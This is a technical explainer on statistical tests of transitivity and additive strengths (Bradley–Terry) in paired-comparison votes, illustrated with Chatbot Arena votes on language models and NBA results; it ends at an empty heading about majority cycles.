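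Now suppose A wins only 52% of its votes against C. The observed majorities still rank A above B and B above C, but raising C's share from 48% to 50% gives a test statistic of only 0.48, so the test can no longer verify weak transitivity. With the other shares unchanged, A would need at least 168 of the 300 votes against C, or 56%, for the test to verify it. If A's share stayed at 52%, each pair would need about 2,640 votes.

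### Three models are enough

The critical values come from the case in which the test is most likely to make a mistake. A and B are exactly even, B and C are exactly even, and C always beats A. Weak transitivity fails here, because A wins at least half its votes against B and B wins at least half against C, but A never beats C. Since C's share against A is 100%, only A's share against B or B's share against C can fall below one half in the sample. A quarter of the time neither does, and the statistic is zero. Half the time one of them does, which gives a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The remaining quarter of the time both do, which gives two degrees of freedom. The critical value c for a significance level α therefore solves

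½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c) = α

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom.

The same critical values apply to any number of models, so an analyst with 50 models doesn't need to correct for having checked 19,600 sets of three. If weak transitivity fails on a leaderboard, it fails for some set of three, and the leaderboard can pass only if that set passes. The chance of wrongly passing a leaderboard therefore can't be greater than it would be for three models alone. It can be as large, because we can add models that lose every vote to the original three and so never affect the result. Toyoda proves that this equality is exact for any number of votes, although the chi-bar-square distribution is only a large-sample approximation.

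However, every one of those sets must pass. Two nearly equal models don't prevent this if, for each other model, both clearly beat it or both clearly lose to it, because either order of the two is then consistent. With three nearly equal models, passing can require many votes. If Bradley–Terry holds and three neighbours on a leaderboard are 10 points apart, they need about 2,550 votes on each pair for the expected shares to reach the 5% critical value. Collecting that many for all 1,225 pairs of 50 models would take 3.1 million votes.

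In Toyoda's simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, the worst-case error rate was close to 5%. He compares his test with one that Haddenhorst and colleagues published in 2021, which counts votes as they arrive. That test declares a winner for a pair once one item has a large enough lead, and stops when the declared winners either form a cycle or make one impossible. It assumes that every win probability differs from 50% by more than a margin chosen in advance. With three items and a margin of 4 percentage points, Toyoda's version requires a lead of about 23 votes. An exactly even pair will reach that lead by chance if voting goes on long enough, so in Toyoda's worst case the test made more mistakes as votes accumulated. It was generally better than Toyoda's test at verifying an order when every favourite won 55% of the time, but his was better when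 favourites won 65%.

### Testing strong transitivity

A likelihood-ratio test can also use strong transitivity as its null hypothesis. For each possible order of the models, we find the win probabilities that best fit the votes while satisfying the inequalities that strong transitivity sets for that order. The test statistic again compares the best of these fits with the unrestricted fit. Its chi-bar-square distribution depends on which inequalities hold as exact equalities, so the critical value is harder to find than for weak transitivity.

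In the example where A wins 56% against B, B wins 58% against C and A wins 52% against C, the observed shares violate strong transitivity. The best fit that satisfies strong transitivity gives all three favourites a win probability of 55.3%, and the test statistic is 2.27. A valid critical value at the 5% level must be at least 2.71, because the null hypothesis includes cases where only one inequality holds as an equality. The test therefore does not reject strong transitivity, but the same 900 votes are not enough to verify even weak transitivity. Reporting only the first result would make the ranking look far better supported than it is.

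Toyoda leaves open the problem of finding a test that verifies strong transitivity. Near-ties would make this harder than verifying weak transitivity, because the test would have to establish from the votes that the slightly better of two models does at least as well as the other against every third model, and each of those differences may be tiny. Exact additivity is even more demanding because it requires equalities between log-odds.

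### Arena votes and the tests' assumptions

Toyoda's test assumes that every pair of models received the same number of votes and that all votes are independent. Arena votes violate both assumptions, because some pairs are compared far more often than others, some may never be compared, and one person can vote several times. The test also doesn't accommodate votes for a tie.

Fitting Bradley–Terry ratings is less demanding because it doesn't require comparisons for every pair. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a taste test of four versions of a product, with 140 comparisons for one pair, between 54 and 63 for four others, and none for the last. The ratings exist as long as the comparisons connect all the items and no group of items wins every comparison against the rest. The model estimates the missing result by assuming additivity. A test of transitivity can't fill gaps with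 that assumption, because additivity already implies transitivity.

How much a missing pair matters depends on how its two items did against the others. In Bradley's example, version 2 beat the other three and version 1 lost to the other three, so the majorities would give a ranking whichever way the missing contest between versions 3 and 4 went. But if A beats B, B beats C, and A has never met C, the votes are equally compatible with a ranking and a cycle, and more votes on the other two pairs can't settle which it is.

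Unequal numbers of votes are easier to handle when computing the statistic, because each share can have its own n. But Toyoda proves his error rates only for equal numbers, and lists unequal and missing comparisons as a problem for future work. For now, an analyst could restrict the test to models that have all met one another and randomly discard votes until every pair has the same number. This would discard many votes from the pairs that have the most. Singh and Davidov's *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) allows unequal and missing comparisons, but it tests additivity, and mainly for results measured on a continuous scale.

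Dependence between votes is a more serious problem, because it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 300 votes on each pair in the first example came from 100 people who each cast the same vote three times. Each pair would then have only 100 independent votes, and the statistic would fall from 12.04 to 4.01, just below the 5% critical value. Real voters are less repetitive, but an analyst can check how much the dependence matters by rerunning the test with only one vote per person. For laboratory experiments, Regenwetter and colleagues recommend putting unrelated choices between the choices being studied so that people don't just repeat their earlier answers.

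The tests also assume that a pair of models has the same win probability in every vote. Arena's prompts and voters change over time, and models join at different dates. If A met B mostly on short questions, B met C mostly on coding tasks, and C met A mostly on long documents, the pooled votes could form a cycle even if the models had a consistent order on each kind of prompt. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would make the cycle more statistically significant, but would not show that it would remain if all three pairs were compared on the same prompts.

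## How can votes be tested for additive strengths?

Votes can support a consistent order of models and still contradict their ratings, because ratings also predict the size of each majority. This prediction is in one respect easier to test than an order, because additivity requires exact equalities between log-odds, which can be tested with the ordinary chi-square distribution. Weak and strong transitivity are inequalities, so their tests need special critical values.

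### The cycle criterion

In the running example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C. We can add up the log-odds of each model over the next around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. If A's log-odds over C are 1.2, as Bradley–Terry predicts, then C's over A are −1.2 and the sum is zero. If A wins only 65% of its votes against C, then C's log-odds over A are −0.6 and the sum is 0.6.

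The cycle criterion extends this to any number of models: strengths that reproduce all the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a short proof. If strengths exist, the sum around the triangle is

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

and the terms cancel in the same way around a longer loop. For the converse, suppose every loop sums to zero. Choose a reference model R and define each model's strength as the sum of the log-odds along any chain of compared models leading from it to R. It doesn't matter which chain we use, because two chains with different totals would form a loop with a non-zero sum, out along one and back along the other. If A and B have met, one chain from A to R goes through B first, so s_A is the log-odds of A over B plus s_B. The difference s_A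 − s_B is then the log-odds of A over B, as Bradley–Terry requires.

If E pairs of models have met and these pairs connect all K models, we only have to check E − (K − 1) suitably chosen loops, because they determine the rest. If every pair of 50 models has met, the 1,176 triangles that contain one particular model are enough.

A majority cycle always produces a non-zero sum, since positive log-odds can't add up to zero. But the sum can also be non-zero without one. In the example with a sum of 0.6, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the majorities give a consistent ranking. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, accordingly treat cyclicality and intransitivity as different properties. Checking only for majority cycles will miss most of the ways additivity can fail.

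### Splitting the log-odds in two

The Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds into differences between strengths and a remainder, called the cyclic component. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), by Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, introduced it to the study of rankings. To compute it, we find the strengths whose differences best fit the log-odds by least squares, usually weighting each pair by its number of votes, and then subtract those differences from the log-odds to get the cyclic component.

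With three models and equal numbers of votes, you can do this by hand by dividing the loop sum of 0.6 equally among the three pairs and subtracting 0.2 from each.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Part given by strengths | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Cyclic component | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The strengths are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The part given by strengths and the cyclic component are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 1.04 and 0.12, add up to the sum of the squared log-odds, 1.16. The cyclic share is therefore 0.12/1.16, or about 10%. For these three models to form a majority cycle in the same direction, the cyclic component would have to exceed 0.8 on each pair, four times its actual size.

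A Bradley–Terry fit gives slightly different strengths (0.81, 0.59 and 0) because it matches win probabilities instead of log-odds. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that when the outcomes are wins and losses, this difference remains even if the set of comparisons is complete and balanced.

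The cyclic share also depends on how many votes each pair receives. If A and C had a quarter as many votes as each of the other pairs, the weighted decomposition would assign 0.4 of the 0.6 loop sum to that pair and 0.1 to each of the others. The cyclic share would fall to about 7%, although the win probabilities and the loop sum would stay the same. This makes cyclic shares hard to compare between leaderboards.

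If some pairs have never met, checking triangles may not be enough. Suppose the only contests are A against B, B against C, C against D and D against A. There are no triangles to check, but the log-odds around the ring of four can still have a non-zero sum. Jiang and his co-authors call the part of the cyclic component that doesn't come from triangles "harmonic". It is zero if every pair has met.

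### The likelihood-ratio test

Real votes almost never give loop sums of exactly zero, so we have to ask whether the sums are larger than chance would produce. The standard test compares Bradley–Terry with a model that gives every pair its own win probability. First, fit the strengths and calculate how many votes they predict for one model in each pair. Then compute

G = 2 Σ [w ln(w/m) + (n − w) ln((n − w)/(n − m))]

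where the sum runs over the pairs that have met, n is the number of votes on the pair, w is the number its first model won, and m is the number that the fitted strengths predict. If Bradley–Terry is true and there are enough votes on each pair, G follows a chi-square distribution with E − (K − 1) degrees of freedom, one for each independent loop.

In the example with 300 votes per pair, A wins 56% against B, B wins 58% against C, and A wins 52% against C. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts 52%, 54% and 56% for these pairs. G is 5.81 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 1.6%, so the test rejects additivity at the 5% level. The same 900 votes were too few to reject strong transitivity or to verify weak transitivity. If the first two results were exact, strong transitivity would require A to win at least 58% against C, while additivity would require 64%, which is further from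 the observed 52%.

### Simulating the cyclic share

The chi-square approximation is unreliable if many pairs have only a few votes. A parametric bootstrap avoids it by simulating votes for which Bradley–Terry is true. Xing does this with the cyclic share, using votes from Chatbot Arena:

1. Estimate each pair's win probability as (w + ½)/(n + 1), which keeps the log-odds finite when one model has won every vote, and compute the cyclic share.
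2. Fit Bradley–Terry to the votes.
3. Simulate new votes from the fitted win probabilities, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the data.
4. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated votes, and repeat the simulation 2,000 times.

The p-value is the proportion of simulations with a cyclic share at least as large as the one in the real votes. The simulations are needed because sampling noise produces a cyclic component even when strengths are additive. A share of 4%, for example, is evidence against additive strengths only if simulated additive votes rarely produce a share that large.

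For the 900 votes above, the cyclic share is 46%, which is high because the three models are nearly equal and strengths explain little. A normal approximation to the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 5%, compared with 1.6% for the likelihood-ratio test. The p-values differ because calculating the share involves dividing by the total. Xing proves that, when log-odds are small, the best set of strengths loses information per vote equal to one eighth of the weighted mean square of the cyclic component. G is therefore roughly a quarter of the number of votes times that mean square, or 5.9 in the example. So G measures the cyclic component itself, whereas the share also depends on the measured differences between the models, which are mostly noise when the models are nearly equal. One can also bootstrap G, as Xing does, and I see little reason to prefer the share as a test statistic, though it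 is easier to interpret as a description.

### Direct against indirect comparisons

Additivity also predicts that, when all three pairs among models A, B and C have been compared, A's direct log-odds over C should equal an indirect figure, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. This can be tested by plotting the direct figure against the indirect one for every such trio and fitting a line through the origin. Under additivity the slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means that head-to-head contests are closer than the indirect figures imply. In the three-model example, the indirect and direct figures are −0.2 and 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 and 0.8 for B over C, and 1.2 and 0.6 for A over C, which gives a slope of 0.53.

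Sampling noise also lowers the slope, because errors in the indirect figures spread the points horizontally. Even if additivity holds, with true log-odds typically about 0.4 and 100 votes per pair, the expected slope is only about two thirds.

Averaging the indirect figures over all shared opponents reduces the noise but also hides the violations. Suppose 50 models have all met equally often and the true cyclic share is 10%. Even without sampling noise, the slope would be about 0.81 with one opponent at a time, but 0.995 with the average over all 48 shared opponents, because the cyclic component almost cancels out in the average. It is safer to keep the opponents separate and compare the slope with slopes from votes simulated under the Bradley–Terry fit. The simulations also account for each pair's votes entering many of the points, which ordinary regression standard errors ignore.

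### Continuous outcomes and a basketball example

Singh and Davidov published their lack-of-fit tests in April 2026, mainly for outcomes such as winning margins. They assume that each comparison of i and j gives a true mean difference plus random error with variance σ². Additivity means that every mean difference equals μ_i − μ_j, where μ is an item's merit. After estimating the merits by least squares, they compute the residual statistic

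R = Σ n_ij (ȳ_ij − (μ̂_i − μ̂_j))²

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j and ȳ_ij is their average outcome. If additivity holds and the errors are normal, R is σ² times a chi-square variable with E − (K − 1) degrees of freedom, the same number as for votes.

In simulations with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and violations in two triangles, this test detected the violation 82% of the time. The Kendall–Babington Smith count of circular triads detected it 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A test limited to preselected triangles can do better if the selection is right, but does much worse if it is wrong. In one simulation, a test of the wrong triangles had a power of 35%, against more than 99% for R.

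Singh and Davidov also extend the test to large, sparse sets of comparisons in which each pair has met once or not at all. Without repeated comparisons, an analyst can't tell random error from a violation within a pair. They therefore require the analyst to name a small group of suspect items in advance and estimate the error variance from the others. With six suspects and half of all pairs compared, power was 55% for 30 items and 42% for 200. With a third of pairs compared, it was 43% and 31%. On a leaderboard, analysts usually don't know which models to suspect, and Singh and Davidov acknowledge that finding them may be as hard as detecting the violation.

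For wins and losses, they replace the difference in merits with the Bradley–Terry win probability and ȳ with the observed share of wins. They report that this works in preliminary experiments but is not fully satisfactory, because it ignores that the data are binary. Dividing each term by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted win probability, would give Pearson's chi-square statistic, which is 5.80 for the 900 votes above, almost identical to G.

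Singh and Davidov tested nine National Basketball Association seasons from 2015–16 to 2024–25, omitting 2019–20 because of the pandemic. The p-value was below 0.0002 in eight seasons and 0.045 in 2023–24. These low p-values may not all reflect cyclic strengths. Singh and Davidov describe the data only as game outcomes. If they coded these as wins and losses, the linear model could fail even under Bradley–Terry, because differences in win probability aren't additive. Home advantage could matter too, since two teams meet only a few times a season and may not play equally often at each venue.

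Their claim that intransitivity is pervasive in the league has weaker support. They removed teams until no three teams' win rates formed a cycle, letting a 50% win rate count in either team's favour, and labelled 12 of the 30 teams cyclical in 2023–24. With so few games per pair, chance alone would produce many such cycles. The label also mostly doesn't persist, since a team labelled cyclical in one season had a 51% chance of the same label in the next, compared with 39% for other teams.

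### What limits detection

Comparisons can reveal a violation of additive strengths only if they include a closed loop. If an evaluation compares each model only with a single baseline, additive strengths can fit any results exactly. G and R are then both zero, with no degrees of freedom, however many votes are collected. Singh and Davidov prove this for R, but their further claim that detection requires a triangle is too strong. In the ring of four described earlier, R has one degree of freedom and can detect a non-zero sum around the ring.

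When loops exist, the number of votes needed to detect them grows as the inverse square of the loop sum. For the triangle with a sum of 0.6, about 290 votes per pair give an 80% chance of rejecting additivity at the 5% level. A sum of 0.1 would take roughly 10,000 per pair. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, derive a limit on what any test can detect. They measure a violation by the typical difference between the actual win probabilities and the closest ones that additive strengths can produce. If every pair of n models has met k times, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling either the votes per pair or the number of models halves it. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) had already established matching upper and lower bounds for Bradley–Terry. Makur and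 Singh's upper and lower bounds don't match for rings and grids.

Violations of additivity are harder to detect when some pairs have few votes. The least certain log-odds in a loop limits the precision of the loop sum. For a triangle with 1,000 votes on two pairs and 20 on the third, the sum has a standard error of about 0.48, nearly all of it from the third pair. Such pairs also add degrees of freedom to a global test but little evidence. Singh and Davidov simulated a violation confined to one well-compared triangle among 30 items. The test on all pairs detected it 11% of the time, but leaving out pairs with fewer than ten comparisons raised this to 68%. An analyst who leaves out pairs must base the cutoff on the number of votes and choose it before seeing the results.

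The tests can also reject additivity when it is true. They assume that each pair's votes have binomial variance, like independent tosses of one biased coin. Varied prompts and tastes don't break this assumption if every vote is a fresh draw from the same population, but repeat voters and changes in the population over time do. If the variance is 10% higher than binomial, G is 10% higher on average. With 50 models that have all been compared with each other, a test at the 5% level would then reject additivity about three quarters of the time when it is true.

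Xing's bootstrap doesn't protect against this, because it simulates binomial votes. We also can't estimate the extra variance from individual votes, since the variance of a string of wins and losses depends only on the proportion of wins. We can detect it by grouping votes by voter or by week and checking whether the groups differ more than binomial votes would. Resampling whole voters instead of single votes would account for people who vote more than once.

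### Is the link at fault?

A non-zero sum of log-odds may mean that no strengths exist, or only that the link function isn't logistic. To apply the same criterion to another link F, we replace the log-odds with F⁻¹(P), the difference in strength that gives a win probability of P under F. Makur and Singh's test works for any link that the analyst specifies in advance and that meets some smoothness conditions.

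Changing the link usually makes little difference among closely matched models, because any smooth link is nearly a straight line around 50%. For the 900 votes above, the loop sum is 2.4 standard errors from zero with either the logistic or the normal link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of links in which two players score points at random, at rates that depend on their strengths, and the first to reach a set number wins. If one point is enough, the link is logistic. If two points are needed and the gaps in strength are 0.4 and 0.8, the log-odds around the triangle sum to −0.03. Detecting a sum that small would take more than 100,000 votes on each pair, so a wrong link of this kind couldn't plausibly explain a sum of 0.6.

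Yamasaki proposes learning the link from the data. His method starts with the logistic link and fits the strengths, then finds the non-decreasing curve that best relates differences in strength to win rates, and repeats the two steps. He reports better predictions and rankings for football, baseball and tennis. If a learned link removes the misfit, the logistic link was the problem. If a clear misfit remains, that suggests no link fits, but the algorithm may also have missed the best strengths, since it isn't guaranteed to find them. The curve has no fixed number of parameters, so judging the misfit would again require simulated votes. It would also make sense to weight pairs by their number of votes, which Yamasaki's formula doesn't do.

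If the win probabilities violate strong transitivity, as they do when A wins only 65% against C, no link can reproduce them, so an analyst can skip the fitting. Even when they satisfy it, there may be no link that reproduces them, as in the earlier example with a fourth model.

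## Do human votes on language models fit one strength per model?

Human votes on language models do not exactly fit one strength per model. Two studies from 2026 tested additivity on public releases of Arena votes, and both rejected it. The departures from additivity are small, and the clearest ones involve closely related models. The evidence for majority cycles is much weaker.

### A test of all the loops together

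Xing started with 57,477 battles between 64 models, dropped ties (31% of the battles) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 votes per pair. The filters removed more than 60% of the decisive votes, and the 74 pairs are only 15% of the possible pairs among the 32 models. They still contain 43 independent loops in which additivity could fail.

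The cyclic share in the real votes was 4.2%. In the simulations, where Bradley–Terry was true, noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulated shares were as high as the real one (p = 0.008). The likelihood-ratio test gave a similar result, with G = 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom and p = 0.007 from simulated votes.

Noise alone would therefore be expected to produce more than half of the 4.2%. Xing also measured the misfit as lost information. The best set of strengths loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to giving each pair its own win probability. The one-eighth rule predicts 0.0038 bits, which is close given that the rule assumes small log-odds and the largest here are near 1.8. Subtracting the loss that noise would cause leaves roughly 0.0013 bits. For evenly matched models, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in win probability,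 or 15 Elo points.

The most extreme loop sum for any triangle was about 3.0 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles Xing examined. The triangles with the largest sums tended to include closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4, but Xing attaches no significance to this.

The result remained significant at a higher threshold of 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008) and, more narrowly, at a lower one of 50 (p = 0.046). When ties counted as half wins, the p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant once Xing also included sparsely compared pairs. Half wins pull all the log-odds towards zero, which would make a real violation harder to detect. But Chiang and colleagues counted ties this way in their own ratings, and Xing's evidence is borderline for ratings of that kind.

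Another concern is that G would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the variance were about 20% above binomial. Taken alone, the G result is decent but not overwhelming evidence against exact additivity.

### Votes between related models

A global test can't identify which pairs are responsible. Bakshi and colleagues tested a narrower prediction, suggested by Debreu's example of two recordings of a symphony, that votes between near-copies should be more lopsided than their ratings imply. Their main dataset has 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024.

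Before using any votes, they labelled every pair of models from public names and model cards:

- A version pair is one model at different dates or in different modes, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4.
- A size pair comes from the same lab and generation but differs in size or tier, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, Meta's models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.
- A same-lab pair comes from different generations of one lab's models.
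- All other pairs are unrelated.

The labels came first, which matters because an analyst who searched thousands of pairs for unusually lopsided ones would find some by chance. And if every pair could have its own decisiveness, the analyst couldn't use the votes to separate decisiveness from strength.

The labels enter the Bradley–Terry equation as a multiplier k, which is the pair's decisiveness:

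logit P(A,B) = k(s_A − s_B)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1, and each kind of related pair has its own k, which the fit estimates together with the strengths. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win probability of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and required at least 50 decisive votes per pair, which left 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Range when leaving out one family |
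|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.34 to 1.43 |
| Size | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.22 to 1.29 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.04 to 1.15 |

The intervals come from resampling whole families of models, because pairs within a family share models and so aren't independent. Resampling pairs or voters gives narrower intervals.

The likelihood-ratio statistic against Bradley–Terry is 177.6 with three degrees of freedom. The votes vary more than binomial votes would, and dividing the statistic by the estimated excess reduces it to 104, which still gives a p-value below 10⁻²¹. This is far stronger evidence against Bradley–Terry than Xing's.

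The multipliers are larger for more closely related models, as one would expect if such models share more quirks. But the intervals for version pairs and size pairs overlap a good deal, so the difference between those two kinds is uncertain. There are also only 17 version pairs, and nine of them are pairs of OpenAI models.

### Llama 3 on the Elo scale

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, a lead of about 105 Elo points. The two models' results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of about 73 points.

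The difference of 4.4 percentage points is about eight times the standard error of the direct result, so noise in the head-to-head votes can't plausibly explain it. Someone who judged the two models only by their results against other models would underestimate the larger model's lead by about 30%. This pair's multiplier is about 1.45, higher than the average for size pairs.

Another of the paper's examples is more striking but less certain. Under plain ratings, yi-large-preview, a model from the lab 01.AI, had a 55% chance of beating its sibling yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. That corresponds to a rating lead of 108 points instead of 35. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the result is about three standard errors from the prediction, but this is weaker evidence because the example was picked out of many pairs.

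### Direct and indirect comparisons

Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting multipliers. For every pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they compared the direct log-odds with the average of the indirect log-odds over those opponents.

Under additivity, the slope would be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for version pairs, 1.23 for size pairs and 1.10 for same-lab pairs. Noise lowers slopes, so it can't explain the values above 1.

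A wrong link function might explain why slopes are steeper for related models. Related models tend to be close in strength, and if the logistic curve were too flat around 50%, close pairs of any kind would look too decisive. The closest fifth of unrelated pairs show a hint of this, with a slope of 1.08. To remove the effect, Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the unrelated pairs to match the gaps in strength of each kind of related pair. The unrelated slopes were then between 0.98 and 1.00. The related slopes still exceeded them by 0.28 for versions (95% interval 0.13 to 0.53), 0.24 for sizes (0.14 to 0.33) and 0.11 for the same lab (0.07 to 0.15). The link function is therefore not the main cause.

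Averaging over shared opponents hides most violations of additivity, so the slope of 0.99 does not show that unrelated pairs are additive. Pearson's chi-square statistic also suggests further misfit. It was 1.71 times its degrees of freedom, and the ratio would be close to 1 if strengths were additive and votes were independent. With roughly 2,500 degrees of freedom, the statistic exceeds its expected value by about 1,800, and the three multipliers account for only about a tenth of that excess.

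The rest could come from violations among unrelated models, or from repeat voters and changes in the voting population. Bakshi and colleagues treat the whole excess as extra variance, which is the cautious choice when testing the multipliers. If the excess were all misfit instead, fitting one strength per model would lose about 0.0011 bits per vote, close to the 0.0013 in Xing's data. Both sets of votes come from the same platform and probably overlap, which weakens the support this agreement provides.

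### Ties among near-copies

Voters called ties more often between related models (44% of battles between versions and 43% of those between sizes) than between unrelated ones (35%). The size of the multipliers therefore depends on how the analysis treats ties.

| Treatment of ties | Version | Size | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, every tie | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
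| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Half a win for each side | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The figures in the last row are low mostly because ties count as half wins. When win rates are near 50%, this shrinks the log-odds roughly in proportion to the share of decisive votes, which is 56% for version pairs and 65% for unrelated pairs. A multiplier of 1.37 for version pairs then becomes 1.37 × 56/65, or 1.18. The same calculation gives 1.10 for size pairs. The half-win results don't contradict the others, because voters tie more often on near-copies but favour one side more heavily when they do choose.

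Davidson's model is more suitable here because it estimates the two tendencies separately. Depending on which ties are counted, its multiplier for versions ranges from 1.21 to 1.43, while those for sizes and for the same lab barely change. When every tie is included, versions are no more decisive than sizes.

### Prompts and timing

Arena shows a new model often in the weeks after its launch and frequently pairs it with its predecessor. If battles between sibling models took place in different weeks from their battles with other models, changes in voters or prompts could make the results between these near-copies look more decisive than they are.

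To check this, Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate strength for each week, so the fit compared each pair only with opponents from the same week. The multipliers were 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13, almost the same as before. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64. They also ran a placebo test on 387 unrelated pairs whose models arrived within 14 days of each other. Those pairs had a multiplier of 0.99, so arriving close together doesn't by itself make votes more decisive.

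A different mix of prompts could have a similar effect. The version multiplier was 1.33 for English prompts and 1.32 for coding prompts. It was 1.37 after reweighting the votes by difficulty, coding, language and turn so that related pairs had the same mix of prompts as unrelated ones. The size multiplier was less stable, at 1.09 on the hardest prompts and 1.51 on the easiest.

In a stricter check, Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts in newer votes into 20 topics and gave each model a separate strength in each topic. The multipliers rose from 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24 rather than disappearing. However, 20 topics is a coarse division, and prompts within a topic can still favour different models.

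The labels also required some judgement. Thirteen models were hard to classify, some because their names were aliases for whichever version was current. Without the related pairs that involve these models, the multipliers were 1.44, 1.27 and 1.12.

### Newer votes and other datasets

The 2025 release contains 135,634 votes cast between April and July of that year on 53 newer models. Among pairs with at least 30 decisive votes, the multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for the same lab. Together they differ from 1 (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for extra variance).

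The individual multipliers are less certain. With the original minimum of 50 votes, the intervals are 0.97 to 2.37 for versions, 1.01 to 1.45 for sizes and 1.00 to 1.34 for the same lab. Bakshi and colleagues say this is not a failed replication, which seems right because both releases are compatible with the same multipliers. Pooling the releases gives 1.35 for versions, 1.25 for sizes and 1.12 for the same lab, but the ordering by relatedness depends on the 2024 votes.

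Fitting strengths and multipliers to the same votes may also inflate the multipliers a little. When the strengths were fitted only to votes between unrelated models, the best single multiplier for all related pairs in the 2025 release was 1.11. Resampling labs gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.28, which includes 1.

On Arena, the platform chooses which models to compare. MultiPref (Miranda et al., 2025) avoids this problem by pairing six models in every combination about 500 times each. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each comparison. From these ratings, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.47 (0.83 to 2.37) for the one size pair and 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for two same-lab pairs. The size multiplier was 1.81 for crowdworkers and 1.14 for experts.

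They also used PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues in which people rated up to four answers on one screen. Treating the top-rated answer as the winner gives multipliers of 1.30, 1.18 and 1.15, all with intervals that include 1. The estimates from both datasets are in the same direction as Arena's, but the datasets are too small to confirm the effect.

The most recent votes in any of these tests date from July 2025, so it is not known whether near-copies among the models that lead the rankings in October 2026 show the same pattern.

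### What the percentages in *Ranking Unraveled* measure

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of turning votes into a ranking, using 244,978 Arena battles between 57 models. The methods are Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko (which also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and a Markov chain method, which ranks models by how often a random walk from losers towards winners visits them. The paper reports figures that readers could easily mistake for a test of stochastic transitivity.

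One test used triples in which model A won the majority of its battles against B, and B won the majority against C. It measured how often each method's final ranking placed the three in the order A, B, C. Bradley–Terry preserved that order for 77.29% of the triples, Elo for 68.24%, Glicko for 56.54% and the Markov chain for 51.38%.

All four percentages come from the same votes, so they can differ only because of the ranking methods. A triple can fail even when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the 23% for Bradley–Terry isn't the share of triples that are intransitive. For example, A may narrowly beat B but have a worse record than B against the other models, so the fitted ranking puts B first.

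Cycles can explain very little of the shortfall. In an appendix, Daynauth and colleagues count 393 majority cycles among the 29,260 possible sets of three from 57 models. Each cycle contains three of their triples (A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B), and a ranking can keep the order of at most one. If every pair had met, a ranking could still have kept the order of about 97% of all the triples.

Daynauth and colleagues apply Kendall and Babington Smith's test to the 393 cycles in the votes. Coin tosses would produce about 7,315 cycles, so the test overwhelmingly rejects coin tossing. They conclude that the inconsistencies in the votes are statistically insignificant. This doesn't follow, because the test would also reject coin tossing if all 393 cycles were genuine.

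The cycles could equally be noise. Each pair has about 150 battles on average, and many have far fewer, so some false cycles among close models are likely. A better comparison would be with the number of cycles in votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry fit, but Daynauth and colleagues don't report that number.

They also analysed SLAM, a smaller dataset with 11 models and 2,858 comparisons on domain-specific tasks. It has 19 cycles, while about 41 would be expected if coin tosses decided the winner of each pair. Bradley–Terry kept the order of 56.67% of its triples. The same objections apply here, and there are only about 50 comparisons per pair.

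### Is there a reliable majority cycle?

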